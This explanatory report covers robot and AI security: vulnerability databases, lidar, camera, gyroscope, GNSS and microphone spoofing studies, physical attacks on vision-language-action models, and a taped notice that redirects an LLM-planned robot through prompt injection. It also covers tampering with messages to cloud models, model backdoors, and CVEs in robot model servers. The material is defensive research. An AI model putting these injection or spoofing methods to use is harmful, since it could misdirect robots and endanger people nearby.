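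The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database on 2 December 2026. It lists known flaws in robots and drones and in the AI software they use. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the database's first results, which use data up to 16 November.

| Result | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All assessed records that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
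| Robot records that an attacker could exploit over a network with no login or user action | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot records that could have serious physical safety effects, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 records required someone to touch the hardware, which fits the flaws in Unitree, Ghost Robotics and Shark products. The 79 per cent figure for "over a network or from nearby" includes Bluetooth range and a robot's private Wi-Fi, so it is not the share of these products that strangers can reach over the internet.

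The test for the 167 robot records is narrow. Under the usual scoring rules, neither Go2 flaw would meet it, because their official scores record that a user has to act, in this case by pressing a button. Both flaws are still serious, because pressing that button is part of using the robot normally.

The group could not confirm a fix for the other 128 robot records, but some of those flaws may have been fixed, since a maker can repair a flaw without announcing it or naming a version. The G1 flaws are a current example. The maker has reportedly released a fix, but the person who found the flaws has not tested it. For AI software, 90 per cent of the records had a confirmed fix. Much of that software is open source, so anyone can read the change that repairs a flaw, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a robot's owner often has no way to find out whether a known flaw is still there.

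The security company VicOne helped build the database. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral", but according to the community's profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, researchers at VicOne's laboratory organise it. VicOne sells security for robots, so it benefits if buyers worry about robots. This commercial interest matters most for the 81 safety judgements, since they depend on opinion. The group stresses that these judgements are its own analysis and not proven attacks.

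### Robots that researchers can afford

Flaws enter a database when somebody buys a robot, examines it and publishes the result. In the IEEE RAS article, Mayoral-Vilches says researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. Laflamme and Ruikai could split the price of a Go2, whereas the industrial arm that the Milan researchers studied cost about $75,000 to install.

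A maker's whole record of known flaws can therefore depend on which robots a few people choose to study. Laflamme helped find all four of the Unitree flaws from 2026. If Laflamme had bought another company's robot in October 2025, that company might now have four more entries and Unitree four fewer, with no change in the security of either.

A maker that welcomes reports can also look less secure than one that ignores them, because more of its flaws are published. Unitree opened a reporting programme and paid for findings, which gives researchers a reason to look harder at its products. Sabouri's comparison of robot dogs from several makers has the same limit, since it relies on public documents and published flaws. Of the sources Sabouri graded, only 15 reported direct tests on four-legged robots, while 74 came from neighbouring fields such as drones and self-driving cars.

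Counting records also doesn't show how many machines each one affects. The Shark flaw may have exposed hundreds of thousands of vacuums, whereas the July 2026 advisory alone added three entries for the Vision 60, which far fewer people own. To estimate how many robots in use are vulnerable, researchers would need to choose products in proportion to their sales and test each one the same way.

Older work suggests that such a survey would find many vulnerabilities. In 2017, researchers at the security company IOActive assessed more than a dozen robots from makers including SoftBank, Universal Robots, UBTECH and Rethink Robotics, and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities, according to IOActive (2026). The researchers chose the robots themselves, so this was not a random sample either. But it covered home and industrial robots from several makers, so the problem is less likely to be limited to one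 careless company.

### A database and a score made for robots

Alias Robotics started the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD) before the Robotic Hacking Community began collecting robot flaws, and *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* invited others to contribute. The RVD separates vulnerabilities from weaknesses, which are mistakes that might be exploitable but that nobody has necessarily shown to be. At one point it listed 236 weaknesses in ROS 2, so that figure is not a count of proven ways to attack a robot.

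In the ROS forum thread *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, the maintainers of the database (RVD) argued that robot engineers needed more than the CVE list. A CVE entry has a number, a short description and references. The RVD was meant to add the effect on a robot, a severity score suited to robots, and advice on reducing the danger. Alias Robotics labels entries by maker, model and severity, so the owner of a Parrot drone can look up that model.

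A participant who signed as Joe objected in the same thread. Joe saw no good reason for roboticists to "strike out on our own" and thought official databases contained few robot flaws because people had not submitted them. Joe's group had obtained three CVE numbers for ROS packages that year. Apache, whose web server is widely used, does not keep a vulnerability database just for its own projects, and Joe saw no reason for ROS to differ.

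This is a strong argument against a separate numbering system, because companies already have tools that check their software against CVE entries. But the RVD could work alongside CVE. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10274* (2020), for example, began as entry 2556 in the RVD. It describes a flaw in MiR's mobile robots, whose access codes were derived from publicly known default passwords, so someone on the robot's network could copy stored data such as indoor maps. Alias Robotics assigned the CVE number itself, under INCIBE's oversight. The extra information is useful if someone keeps it current, which takes continuing work.

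A robot-specific score meets a clearer need. The CVSS 4.0 base scores for the robots described above differ little, apart from one.

| Robot | Flaw | CVSS 4.0 base score |
|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs vacuums | Built-in key and unchecked downloads | 8.6 |
| Unitree Go2 | Programs accepted over DDS | 8.5 |
| Unitree Go2 | Programs accepted from the app | 6.4 |
| Unitree G1 EDU | Local network flaw | 8.7 |
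| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Three flaws | 8.7, 7.7 and 8.7 |

An attacker who takes over a robot vacuum can spy on a household but is unlikely to injure anyone badly with it. Sabouri calculates that a 50-kilogram robot dog moving at 3 metres per second carries 225 joules of kinetic energy, about the same as a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres. The base score does not reflect this difference in physical danger, and the optional safety rating is "not defined" in GCVE's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025), the record of an earlier Vision 60 flaw.

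The Go2 app flaw scored only 6.4, although it too gives an attacker root access to the robot. The scorers seem to have treated the phone app as the vulnerable system and the robot as a system affected afterwards, and CVSS gives less weight to damage beyond the vulnerable system. This may be correct under the rules, but an owner comparing 6.4 with 8.5 could wrongly conclude that the robot was in much less danger.

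The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System, which Alias Robotics helped develop, adds human safety to the severity calculation, along with the effects a flaw in one component has on the robots that contain it. An overflow in a ROS package might only crash a program on a desktop computer, but on a moving robot the same crash could stop the software that detects obstacles.

Safety is harder to score than access or secrecy because it depends on where the robot is and what it is doing. A flaw that lets an attacker move the robot's arm is much less dangerous behind a locked fence than beside a patient's bed. The manufacturer can supply a general score, but the hospital or factory has to adjust it for its own rooms and safety controller.

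## How can a robot's sensors be deceived?

The attacks described so far reached a robot through its network, its app or its maker's servers. An attacker can also change what a robot does without connecting to it, by altering the light, sound or radio waves that reach its sensors. Sensor spoofing means sending a sensor a false physical signal so that its reading is wrong.

Encryption does not prevent this deception, because it protects a reading only after the sensor has taken it. In the stockroom robot, light enters the laser scanner, the scanner's electronics turn it into a distance, and the driver node publishes that distance on a topic. SROS2 protects only the published message. If an attacker faked the light, the distance is already wrong, and SROS2 delivers it intact and authenticated as coming from the robot's own scanner.

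An intruder can also produce a wrong distance by joining the robot's network and publishing false scans, as researchers did over ROS 2 in the RIPA study. Feng and colleagues trace this attack, which starts with an unauthenticated publisher in the DDS domain, separately from one that starts with a laser pulse at the sensor. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, published in 2024, also describes an attacker who replays old laser data inside a vehicle, which could make it brake abruptly. SROS2 would block forged or replayed messages from an unauthorized sender, but it would not stop a false laser pulse.

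### Laser rangefinders

The stockroom robot's scanner is a lidar. It sends out a short pulse of light, waits for the reflection, and computes the distance $d$ from the travel time $t$ and the speed of light $c$:

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

The 2 is there because the light travels to the object and back. A wall 15 metres away returns the pulse after 100 billionths of a second. The lidar repeats this in many directions and collects the results as a set of points called a point cloud.

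A lidar's receiver registers any strong enough light of the right wavelength, so an attacker's laser can overpower the real reflection. To add a false object, the attacker has to know where the lidar is pointing at each instant. Hiding a real object takes less precision, because the attacker only has to replace its points with scattered noise.

Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it very hard for an attacker to add false objects. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, which marks the pulses so the receiver can reject light from other sources. Manufacturers introduced both features to let several lidars work close together, not for security. More complex marks would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

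Before 2025, researchers had attacked only lidars that were stationary or moving at up to 5 km/h, from at most 15 metres away. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on a faster car from farther away in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Their roadside equipment had an infrared camera to find the lidar, a motorised mount to follow it, and lasers to attack it. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres away and was meant to hide a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane.

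At 60 km/h, the attack on one newer lidar hid the pedestrian in at least 96 per cent of measurements until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at this speed without counting reaction time. Without the attack, the detection software found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres. The attacker has to keep the laser on target only briefly, because the car covers the 50 metres from the start of the measurements to the 20-metre mark in three seconds.

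The evidence is weaker for a lidar with pulse fingerprinting. A modified attack hid the pedestrian every time at distances over 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, it did so in only 50 per cent of measurements, and the software missed the pedestrian about as often without an attack, so the attack may have made no difference there.

The researchers also attacked a small vehicle while the Autoware software was driving it. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car, but under attack it failed to detect the mock car and hit it at up to 5 km/h. In another test, which used an older lidar with a predictable scan, a false wall made the vehicle stop from 15 km/h and stay stopped as long as the attack lasted.

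The fast car had a human driver, and the self-driving vehicle was slow. Sato and colleagues think the crash would very likely happen at high speed too, which is plausible, but their test site did not allow them to try it. Their equipment was expensive and could aim only on a straight, flat road. They informed makers of highly automated cars before publishing.

Attackers can also deceive sensors without electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how flat mirrors can redirect a lidar's beams so that it misses real objects or detects ones that aren't there. In tests with Autoware, this corrupted the grid that marks which space is free and led to hazardous driving. A mirror needs no aiming system, but someone has to put it in the right place.

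A robot also uses its lidar to work out its position by matching each scan to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack on this function during a long drive, using a device beside the route. The attacker had to know the route and the type of lidar, which could be easy with a hospital robot that makes the same trip every hour. The study also assumed that the robot found its position with lidar alone, so the result may not apply to the many robots that also count wheel turns or measure their own motion.

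### Cameras

An attacker can dazzle a camera with a laser or project a false picture in front of it. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey, describes a test in which a vehicle took projected traffic signs for real ones. (An adversarial patch is a different problem, because the camera records the printed pattern correctly and the vision model makes the mistake.)

Sound can also deceive a camera. Many cameras use motion sensors to detect shaking, then shift the lens or adjust the image to compensate. Each sensor has a tiny mass on springs, and sound at the right pitch makes the mass vibrate even when the camera is still. The camera then corrects for a movement that did not happen, which blurs the picture. The blur can make object-detection software miss a car or detect one on an empty road. In Northeastern Global News' *There are ghosts in your machine*, Kevin Fu,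 who worked on this research, says the technique creates "false coherent realities" for computers.

Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Poltergeist*, first simulated the blur on 400 road images and ran five object detectors on them. They hid every object they tried to hide, and in 87.9 per cent of attempts they created a false object that would matter to a driver, such as a car or a person.

They then mounted a smartphone in a car and drove around a city at 20 to 30 km/h. An ultrasonic speaker about 10 centimetres from the phone played the sound while the phone filmed.

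| Aim of the attack | Success in simulation | Success in the moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | 100% | 98.3% |
| Create a false object | 87.9% | 43.7% |
| Change what an object appears to be | 95.1% | 43.1% |

Part of the gap arises because the road tests usually aimed for a particular false object, such as a bus, which was much harder in simulation too. Variation between places also contributed, with results ranging from 17.1 per cent for creating a truck in a city lane to 75.7 per cent for creating a bus at a crossroads.

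The 1,800 images are also a smaller sample than they seem, because they came from 12 five-second videos, one for each aim at each of four places, and neighbouring images in a video are nearly identical. The researchers took a clear picture of each scene and computed a suitable sound before starting, and a detector analysed the videos afterwards. The results do not show that an attacker could do this to a passing car, or that the car would crash.

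*Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (2023) extended this research to software that finds lane markings. *Giving AI a Headache* (2026) tested the effect of sound on an off-the-shelf camera with a newer object detector, and concluded that such systems still need to become more robust. A camera without motion-based stabilisation would not have this particular weakness.

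### Motion sensors

Drones and legged robots stay upright using the same general type of motion sensors found in cameras. An accelerometer measures changes in speed, and a gyroscope measures turning. *Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem*, a 2025 survey, cites experiments in which Son and colleagues used sound to destabilise drones through their gyroscopes, and Trippel and colleagues controlled accelerometers' readings. The survey lists such attacks as a threat to humanoids, but the experiments were on drones and on the sensors themselves.

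A more recent attack targets drones that follow a person or car. The drone's camera sits on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to keep the picture steady. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used vibration to make the gyroscope report false turns, so the gimbal swung the camera. Tracking software relies on a target moving smoothly from one image to the next, so when the picture jumped, it often started following somebody else nearby.

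In simulation, the researchers ran 108 trials for each combination of two drone models and five tracking programs. The drone switched to the wrong target in 75.0 per cent of trials and lost its target in another 18.6 per cent. Strong simulated wind rarely caused a switch. The attack succeeded in 95.5 per cent of tests on a real commercial drone, on the bench and in flight. The researchers told the manufacturer, which asked them not to name the product.

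An attacker would need a lot of preparation. In the main version of the attack, someone attaches a small vibrating device and a motion sensor to the gimbal, perhaps while posing as a maintenance technician. The attacker must also study an identical gimbal beforehand, monitor the drone and its target throughout, and have a second person or vehicle close to the target. The researchers also consider attacking from a distance with sound or lasers.

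Software designed to cope with a shaky camera did not help against the attack. Programs that recognise a target by its appearance switched to the wrong person or car more often than those that rely on movement, partly because they began following the other figure instead of losing track completely. Filming at 60 images per second instead of 30 made the attack less successful, because the picture moved less between images.

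### Satellite positioning

A satellite navigation (GNSS) receiver, such as a GPS unit, works out its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals from several satellites. The signal from a nearby transmitter can easily be stronger at the receiver than one from a satellite thousands of kilometres away, and ordinary civilian receivers usually do not check that a signal is genuine.

A crude false satellite signal makes the receiver's calculated position jump, which is easy to notice. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) examines a subtler method on a test vehicle. The false signals first match the real ones and then gradually replace them, so the receiver never loses its signal and the calculated position drifts slowly from the true one. CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, rates this method as highly unlikely, because of the knowledge and equipment it takes,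 but potentially very damaging.

In a classic example from 2013, university researchers used false GPS signals to steer a yacht off its planned route. The stockroom robot does not use GPS indoors, but delivery robots, farm machines and drones often do.

Receivers can detect spoofing by comparing their satellite-based position with other information. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) tests a method that checks a smartphone's GNSS position against its motion sensors and the position it gets from nearby networks. Some of the test data came from real spoofing and jamming at Jammertest 2024, an event in the Norwegian village of Bleik. The equipment there included handheld and fixed jammers and programmable radios.

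The comparison can miss small false shifts, because genuine GNSS positions in the study were mostly off by 3 to 10 metres. Network positions also typically arrived only every 3 to 10 seconds, compared with every second for GNSS. An attacker who moves the position slowly therefore has some time before the difference becomes obvious. Such small shifts matter more for a robot on a narrow pavement than for a ship at sea.

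### Microphones

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into an electrical signal. Its electronics can also turn ultrasound, which people cannot hear, into a signal that resembles speech. A laser aimed at the microphone can produce such a signal too if its brightness varies in the right way. Speech-recognition software then transcribes the signal as a command that nobody in the room heard.

For a robot that takes spoken orders, a false command is more serious than noise on a lidar because it can change the whole task rather than one measurement. An attacker can also drown out the real command with strong ultrasound, which leaves the robot without an order.

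### What happens to a vision-language-action model?

Gong and colleagues point out that robots with foundation models inherit these weaknesses from conventional robots. A VLA model may also lack a separate obstacle map or planner that could show that something is wrong.

In the 2026 conference paper *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues tested eight physical attacks on four VLA models. Six attacks disturbed the cameras with lasers, projected light, electromagnetic interference or ultrasound, and two affected the microphone. The models were OpenVLA, a newer version called OpenVLA-OFT, and two related models, π0 and π0-fast.

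Most of the testing was in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles household objects. The team recorded the effects of some attacks on real sensors and modelled others using earlier research, then added these effects to the simulated images and instructions. Each camera attack had a weak, a medium and a strong setting. Four groups of tasks tested spatial arrangements, different objects, different goals, and long sequences.

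OpenVLA was the most fragile. It completed 88.4 per cent of the object tasks without an attack, but only 1.8 per cent with the weakest ultrasonic blur. The same blur lowered the other three models' success rates by less than 10 percentage points on every group of tasks. Those models could use several camera views, which probably helped. Dazzling, blurring and cutting the image apart did the most damage because they removed the information about where objects were. Projected light and coloured stripes usually left the objects recognisable.

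The microphone mattered more for some tasks than for others. When the scene stayed the same and only the goal changed, all four models completed about 10 per cent of tasks or fewer without an instruction. In the other groups, some models could often guess the task from the scene. A false spoken order to stay still stopped OpenVLA-OFT almost completely but barely affected π0-fast. Lu and colleagues suggest that π0 and π0-fast may have memorised which actions go with which scenes. A robot that resists a false order because it makes little use of language may also ignore a real change of plan.

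The team then tried the attacks on a real robot arm with two cameras and a microphone. The task was to pick up a block and place it somewhere else. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of 10.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser dazzling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected light | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coloured stripes from a laser | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
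| Coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Image cut apart by electromagnetic interference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultrasonic blur | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Microphone jammed | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| False spoken order | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The arm dropped objects, hit things, grasped the wrong item or moved erratically. Lu and colleagues say these results agree strongly with the simulation, but the agreement is poor for several camera attacks. Projected light hardly affected π0-fast in the simulator, whereas the real robot failed all 10 attempts. The simulation may therefore understate the danger of some attacks. With only 10 attempts per entry, small differences mean little, but a drop from 10 successes to 0 is unlikely to be chance. The paper does not state how far the equipment was from the robot, so it is unclear whether a visitor could do this from across a room.

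As a defence, the researchers used adversarial training, in which they retrained the models on data that included 30 per cent camera attacks. In simulation, this raised OpenVLA's success on the object tasks under medium ultrasonic blur from zero to 66.6 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT's success on the long tasks under the same blur rose from 36.2 to 92.2 per cent. Performance without an attack fell by about 3 per cent on average, although π0 lost nearly 8 percentage points on the long tasks.

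Even after this training, OpenVLA completed only 3.4 per cent of the object tasks and none of the long ones when interference cut the image apart. The reported tests used the same six types of attack as the training, so they do not show how the models would handle a new one. The training did not include the microphone attacks.

### What an attacker needs and what other sensors can catch

Deceiving one sensor does not always change what a robot does. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. It traced each false reading through the software to see whether it could cause a collision or another physical effect. A false object that appears in a single image may vanish before the robot reacts, because tracking software usually requires several detections.

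The software that processes a sensor's output can also make an attack worse. An object has to seem close to trigger hard braking, and it is difficult to make a modern lidar detect a false car less than 5 metres ahead. But if a false car appears further away and seems to move, prediction software may calculate that it is about to cross the vehicle's path, and the vehicle may brake.

Sensor fusion, which combines readings from different sensors, can stop an attack if the true readings outweigh the false one. The stockroom robot's camera might show a person whom its lidar misses, but if the software gives the lidar more weight, the robot may still fail to detect the person.

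Sato and colleagues consider sensor fusion useful but far from sufficient, because highly automated cars rely so heavily on lidar. They note that lidars on the same car rarely scan the same area, since they would interfere with one another, and that researchers have also found ways to deceive cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. But their self-driving test used only lidar to detect objects, and *SLAMSpoof* assumed that the robot had no other way to find its position, so neither experiment measured how much fusion would have helped. If a robot used several types of sensor, an attacker would have to deceive them at the same moment and in matching ways, which is much harder than what any of these tests required.

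A robot should not count two readings from the same source as independent evidence. Nav2's Collision Monitor reads sensor data directly, so it avoids errors in the costmap. But if both use the same lidar, a laser that hides a person from the costmap also hides the person from the monitor. The speed and force limits in a robot arm's safety controller depend on measurements inside the arm, so a false lidar scan does not change them.

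Some drone swarms check their positions by comparing the drones' reported positions with the distances between them. If false satellite signals shift every reported position by the same amount, the distances still agree and the check misses the attack. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) shows that giving some trusted drones an independent position reference cut the other drones' position error from about 10.1 metres to 0.39 metres.

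Some attacks leave traces in the sensor data. Sato and colleagues say the noise from their attempts to hide objects has a distinctive random pattern that software should be able to recognise, though they did not build a detector for it. They recommend that a vehicle check whether its sensors are working and slow down when they are not.

Slowing down or stopping is usually safe for the stockroom robot, but it lets anyone who can disturb the lidar bring the robot to a halt. A drone over a crowd cannot safely switch off its motors, and a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may cause the crash the check was supposed to prevent.

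## What changes when a foundation model chooses the robot's actions?

Sensor spoofing gives a robot false readings. When a foundation model chooses the robot's actions, an accurate reading, such as a clear picture of a sign, can also make the robot do the wrong thing.

### From information to orders

A conventional robot also reacts to its camera, for example by planning a route round a box on the floor, but a programmer decided in advance what an image could change. An image cannot give the robot a new destination unless somebody programmed the robot to allow that. Some robots do follow commands in printed codes, but only in codes that their programmers listed.

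Gong and colleagues' planning function takes the instruction $u$ and the observations $o_{\le t}$ as separate inputs, but an LLM planner usually receives both in a single prompt. Nothing in the prompt reliably enforces which parts count as instructions, so the model has to infer this from the content. Liu and colleagues conclude that changing something the model relies on can be enough for an attack, so an attacker may not need to touch a ROS node or a motor controller.

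Without its intermediate steps, their model of the loop is:

$$(u, m_t, o_t) \to p_t \to a_t \to x_{t+1}$$

The new input is $m_t$, which stands for the conversation so far, the robot's long-term memory and any documents it has looked up. The system uses its inputs to produce a plan and an action. The action changes the robot's surroundings ($x_{t+1}$), which the sensors observe again. Anyone who can alter one of the three inputs can affect every step that follows.

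Memory can also make an attack last. If the robot stores an attacker's text, the text may return in later prompts after the attacker has left.

### A notice on shelf three

Suppose a nurse asks the stockroom robot to take two boxes of medium gloves to a ward. A visitor has taped a notice to shelf three saying that deliveries now go to the loading bay.

If the nurse had ordered from the tablet of the conventional robot, the notice would have had no effect. The camera would have recorded it, but no program would have connected its words to the delivery address. With an LLM planner that uses the camera, the order could go wrong as follows:

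1. The camera node publishes an accurate image of the shelf and the notice.
2. A vision model turns the image into a description of the scene, which includes the text of the notice.
3. Other software puts this description into the prompt, together with the nurse's request and the list of skills.
4. The LLM planner returns a plan that ends at the loading bay.
5. The translator recognises the skill and finds the loading bay on the map, so it sends the goal to Nav2.
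6. Nav2 computes a clear path, and the robot drives there.

None of the robot's protections would stop this. The goal has the right format and comes from a node with a valid SROS2 certificate and the right permissions. The Collision Monitor reacts to obstacles and the safety controller to excessive speed or force, but this journey involves none of these. Sending gloves to the loading bay is a nuisance, but the same mistake with urgent medicine could hurt a patient.

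The planner might also ignore the notice. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports that text in a robot's surroundings can take over its decisions without anyone hacking its software. *RIPA* (2026) tests injection through the sensors of a simulated ROS 2 robot.

Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, looked for the design features that make such a journey possible. They diagrammed a wheeled robot whose local server sends requests to a language model in the cloud. The server also receives pictures from a separate camera in the building and information from outside services. They marked six places where data crosses between parts that do not automatically trust each other. They checked each place against STRIDE, a standard list of threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an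 action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

They then followed three attacks from their starting point to the motors. In the shortest, a malicious operator types a harmful instruction. The user interface checks the form of the request but cannot detect harmful intent. The next program assembles the prompt from whatever it receives, and another sends out any plan from the model that it can parse. No component between the user and the robot independently checks whether the plan is safe, so safety depends on the model's training, which the attacker is trying to defeat.

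Another attack follows the same route as the notice. The researchers call its key step "cross-modal translation" because a picture reaches the model as language. The picture can then change the robot's plan, whereas a conventional vision system that misreads a picture gives a wrong label.

The remaining attack uses an outside service that the cloud model consults while it composes its answer. Whoever controls that service can add false site rules, such as a statement that obstacle avoidance is suspended in some area. The exchange happens inside the model provider's systems, so the hospital's server would have no record of it.

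Nagaraja and colleagues analysed a design on paper and did not test it on a robot. The design they drew lacks a safety check, which a careful engineer could add. Their analysis is still useful because it shows where the check would have to go.

### Four attackers, with and without the model

The table compares what four attackers could do to the stockroom robot.

| Attacker | Without a foundation model | Added by the model | Protection that might catch it |
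|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Block the path, move objects or deceive a sensor | Show or speak words that change the task | The safety controller, but only if a movement exceeds its limits |
| Person on the robot's network | With SROS2 off, read topics and send goals or velocities | Change the text and images that reach the model, or attack the model's server | SROS2, but only for traffic that uses DDS |
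| Model supplier | Supply an object detector that misses things, if the robot uses a learned one | Supply a model with a backdoor that affects goals or movements | Limits on movement; a signature confirms who supplied the file but not what the model learned |
| Cloud service | Collect data and, on some robots, send commands or updates | See what the camera sees and write the robot's plans | Software on the robot that checks each plan |

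Of the possible attackers, the passer-by gains the most. Previously, a passer-by could get in the robot's way or corrupt its measurements, but could choose where it went next only by skilfully faking a sensor signal. Now, showing the robot a piece of paper or speaking a few words might be enough. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) warns against sending speech from unidentified people straight to the model, because the robot's safety monitoring then depends on the same input used to select its actions.

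The person on the network gains least when a foundation model chooses the robot's actions, since an unprotected ROS 2 system already gives them so much access. TLS protects the connection to the cloud service from outsiders, but the service itself receives everything in readable form.

### Would an attacker bother with the model?

Someone who can publish on an unsecured topic can already send velocity commands to the wheels, without having to write a misleading sign and hope the model obeys it. On this view, research on misleading the model is a distraction while so many robots run without SROS2.

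This argument holds for anyone who has reached an unprotected network. Misleading the planner would give that person less control than forging velocity messages, because the translator accepts only the robot's listed skills and Nav2 still steers round obstacles. A forged velocity message bypasses both. A hospital with an open robot network should close it before worrying about notices on shelves.

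But the notice works even though the visitor in the stockroom has no network access. If the hospital secures its middleware by turning on SROS2 with the strict setting, the forged velocity message fails, but the notice works as well as before because the misled planner is an authorised sender. As robot owners protect their networks better, the model becomes a more important way in for attackers.

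An attack that misleads the model may also be harder to investigate than a forged velocity message. The forged message may leave inconsistent records, such as wheels turning while Nav2 had no goal. With the notice, the recorded goal, path and speeds all agree, and the model may even have written a plausible reason for going to the loading bay. An investigator could easily conclude that the robot had made a mistake or that the nurse had asked for the wrong place.

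Nagaraja and colleagues found that no component in their design kept tamper-evident logs, so after an accident nobody could establish whether an operator, a plan, a sensor or someone on the network had caused it. Keeping every prompt and image would help, since the images would show the notice. But Gong and colleagues point out that exhaustive logs create a privacy risk around people. Images from a hospital, for example, would include patients.

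The point about evidence is weaker than the one about access, because a forged message can also be hard to trace when ROS 2 topics are anonymous. The difference when a model chooses the actions is that the records give nobody a reason to investigate.

### Between the robot and the cloud

Many robots will probably depend on remote models. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, describes a future in which a general model in the cloud directs a car or a factory arm without any change to the machine's own software.

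In *From Prompts to Motors*, Shaikh, Varol and Virkki (2025) studied what an attacker could do on the connection between a robot vacuum and its cloud model. They started with a command-line simulation, then used a tabletop set-up, and finally built a physical robot from a commercial vacuum. A Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, connected the robot to ChatGPT, and object-detection software identified nearby objects. The attacker had partial knowledge of the system and could read, insert and change messages between the robot and the model.

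They tried four scenarios with three versions of ChatGPT (ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o mini and ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo). In two scenarios the attacker tampered with what the model received, and in the other two with what it sent back. Gong and colleagues list the effects as hiding information about obstacles, giving the user false reports and replacing safe answers with unsafe motor commands. In an example from *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, the model tells the vacuum to stop cleaning, but the attacker changes the message to an order to continue.

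Shaikh and colleagues concluded that a remote attacker could get past the safety rules and override motor commands. The three versions of ChatGPT are now old, but replacing them would not solve the problem. A better model does not help if the attacker rewrites its answer after it is sent. It also cannot avoid an obstacle that the attacker has deleted from the description, unless something else in the message reveals the obstacle.

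The experiment assumes that the attacker can already change the messages. Properly configured TLS would stop a stranger on the hospital's Wi-Fi from doing that, so the result applies mainly to links without it. TLS would not help if the attacker had taken over the robot's computer or the cloud service.

Gong and colleagues also cite research that inferred when robot vacuums were cleaning and what a household's routines were from the size and timing of encrypted messages. Another attacker might cut the connection. Nagaraja and colleagues warn that a robot without a fail-safe may then keep carrying out its last command indefinitely. If the robot's computer is powerful enough, running the model on it removes these dangers.

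### Flaws in the software that serves the model

A remote model needs a server program that receives the robot's observations and returns its movements. The sender packs data into bytes, and the receiver unpacks it. With some formats, unpacking can also run code, so a program should use them only for data from a sender it trusts. Two well-known robotics projects have had flaws of this kind.

LeRobot is Hugging Face's open-source robotics software. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), its model server and the matching program on the robot unpacked data unsafely from connections that had neither authentication nor encryption, so an attacker who could reach either program over the network could run code on that computer. The flaw affects versions up to 0.5.1. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) gives it a CVSS score of 9.3 under version 4.0 and 9.8 under the older version 3, both critical.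 The Hacker News (2026) notes that LeRobot has nearly 24,000 stars on GitHub, though stars measure interest rather than the number of robots that run it.

Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) announced a newer version on 7 July. A higher version number does not prove that the developers fixed the flaw, so owners should look for explicit confirmation of a fix and keep the server on a network that strangers cannot reach. An earlier LeRobot flaw also involved missing authentication, in code for connecting to a robot remotely. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10772* (2025) lists versions up to 0.3.3 as affected, describes the attack as possible only from the local network, and records that the vendor did not respond to the report.

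The other project is Isaac GR00T, which NVIDIA describes as an open VLA model for humanoid robots. In August 2025, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) described unsafe unpacking of untrusted data that let a remote attacker run code as root without logging in. A companion advisory, *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T secure_server Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), described a function that gave access without checking who was asking. Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to manufacturers, had reported the flaws to NVIDIA in May, and NVIDIA issued an update.

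On 21 August, the day after those advisories came out, NVIDIA received new reports about the same two parts of the software. Zero Day Initiative published the second unpacking flaw on 4 December and the second authentication bypass five days later, again with an update from NVIDIA. The first update may have been incomplete, or the researchers may have found another route to the same weak spots. Either way, an owner who installed only the August update was still exposed to the later flaws.

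The severity scores for the December unpacking flaw also differ. Zero Day Initiative rated it 9.8 because an attacker could use it over a network without a login or any action by a user. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33183* (2025) lists 7.8, which is high but not critical. An owner who sorts updates by score might install this one at once or leave it for a month, depending on the database. The better guide to urgency is whether untrusted computers can connect to the server.

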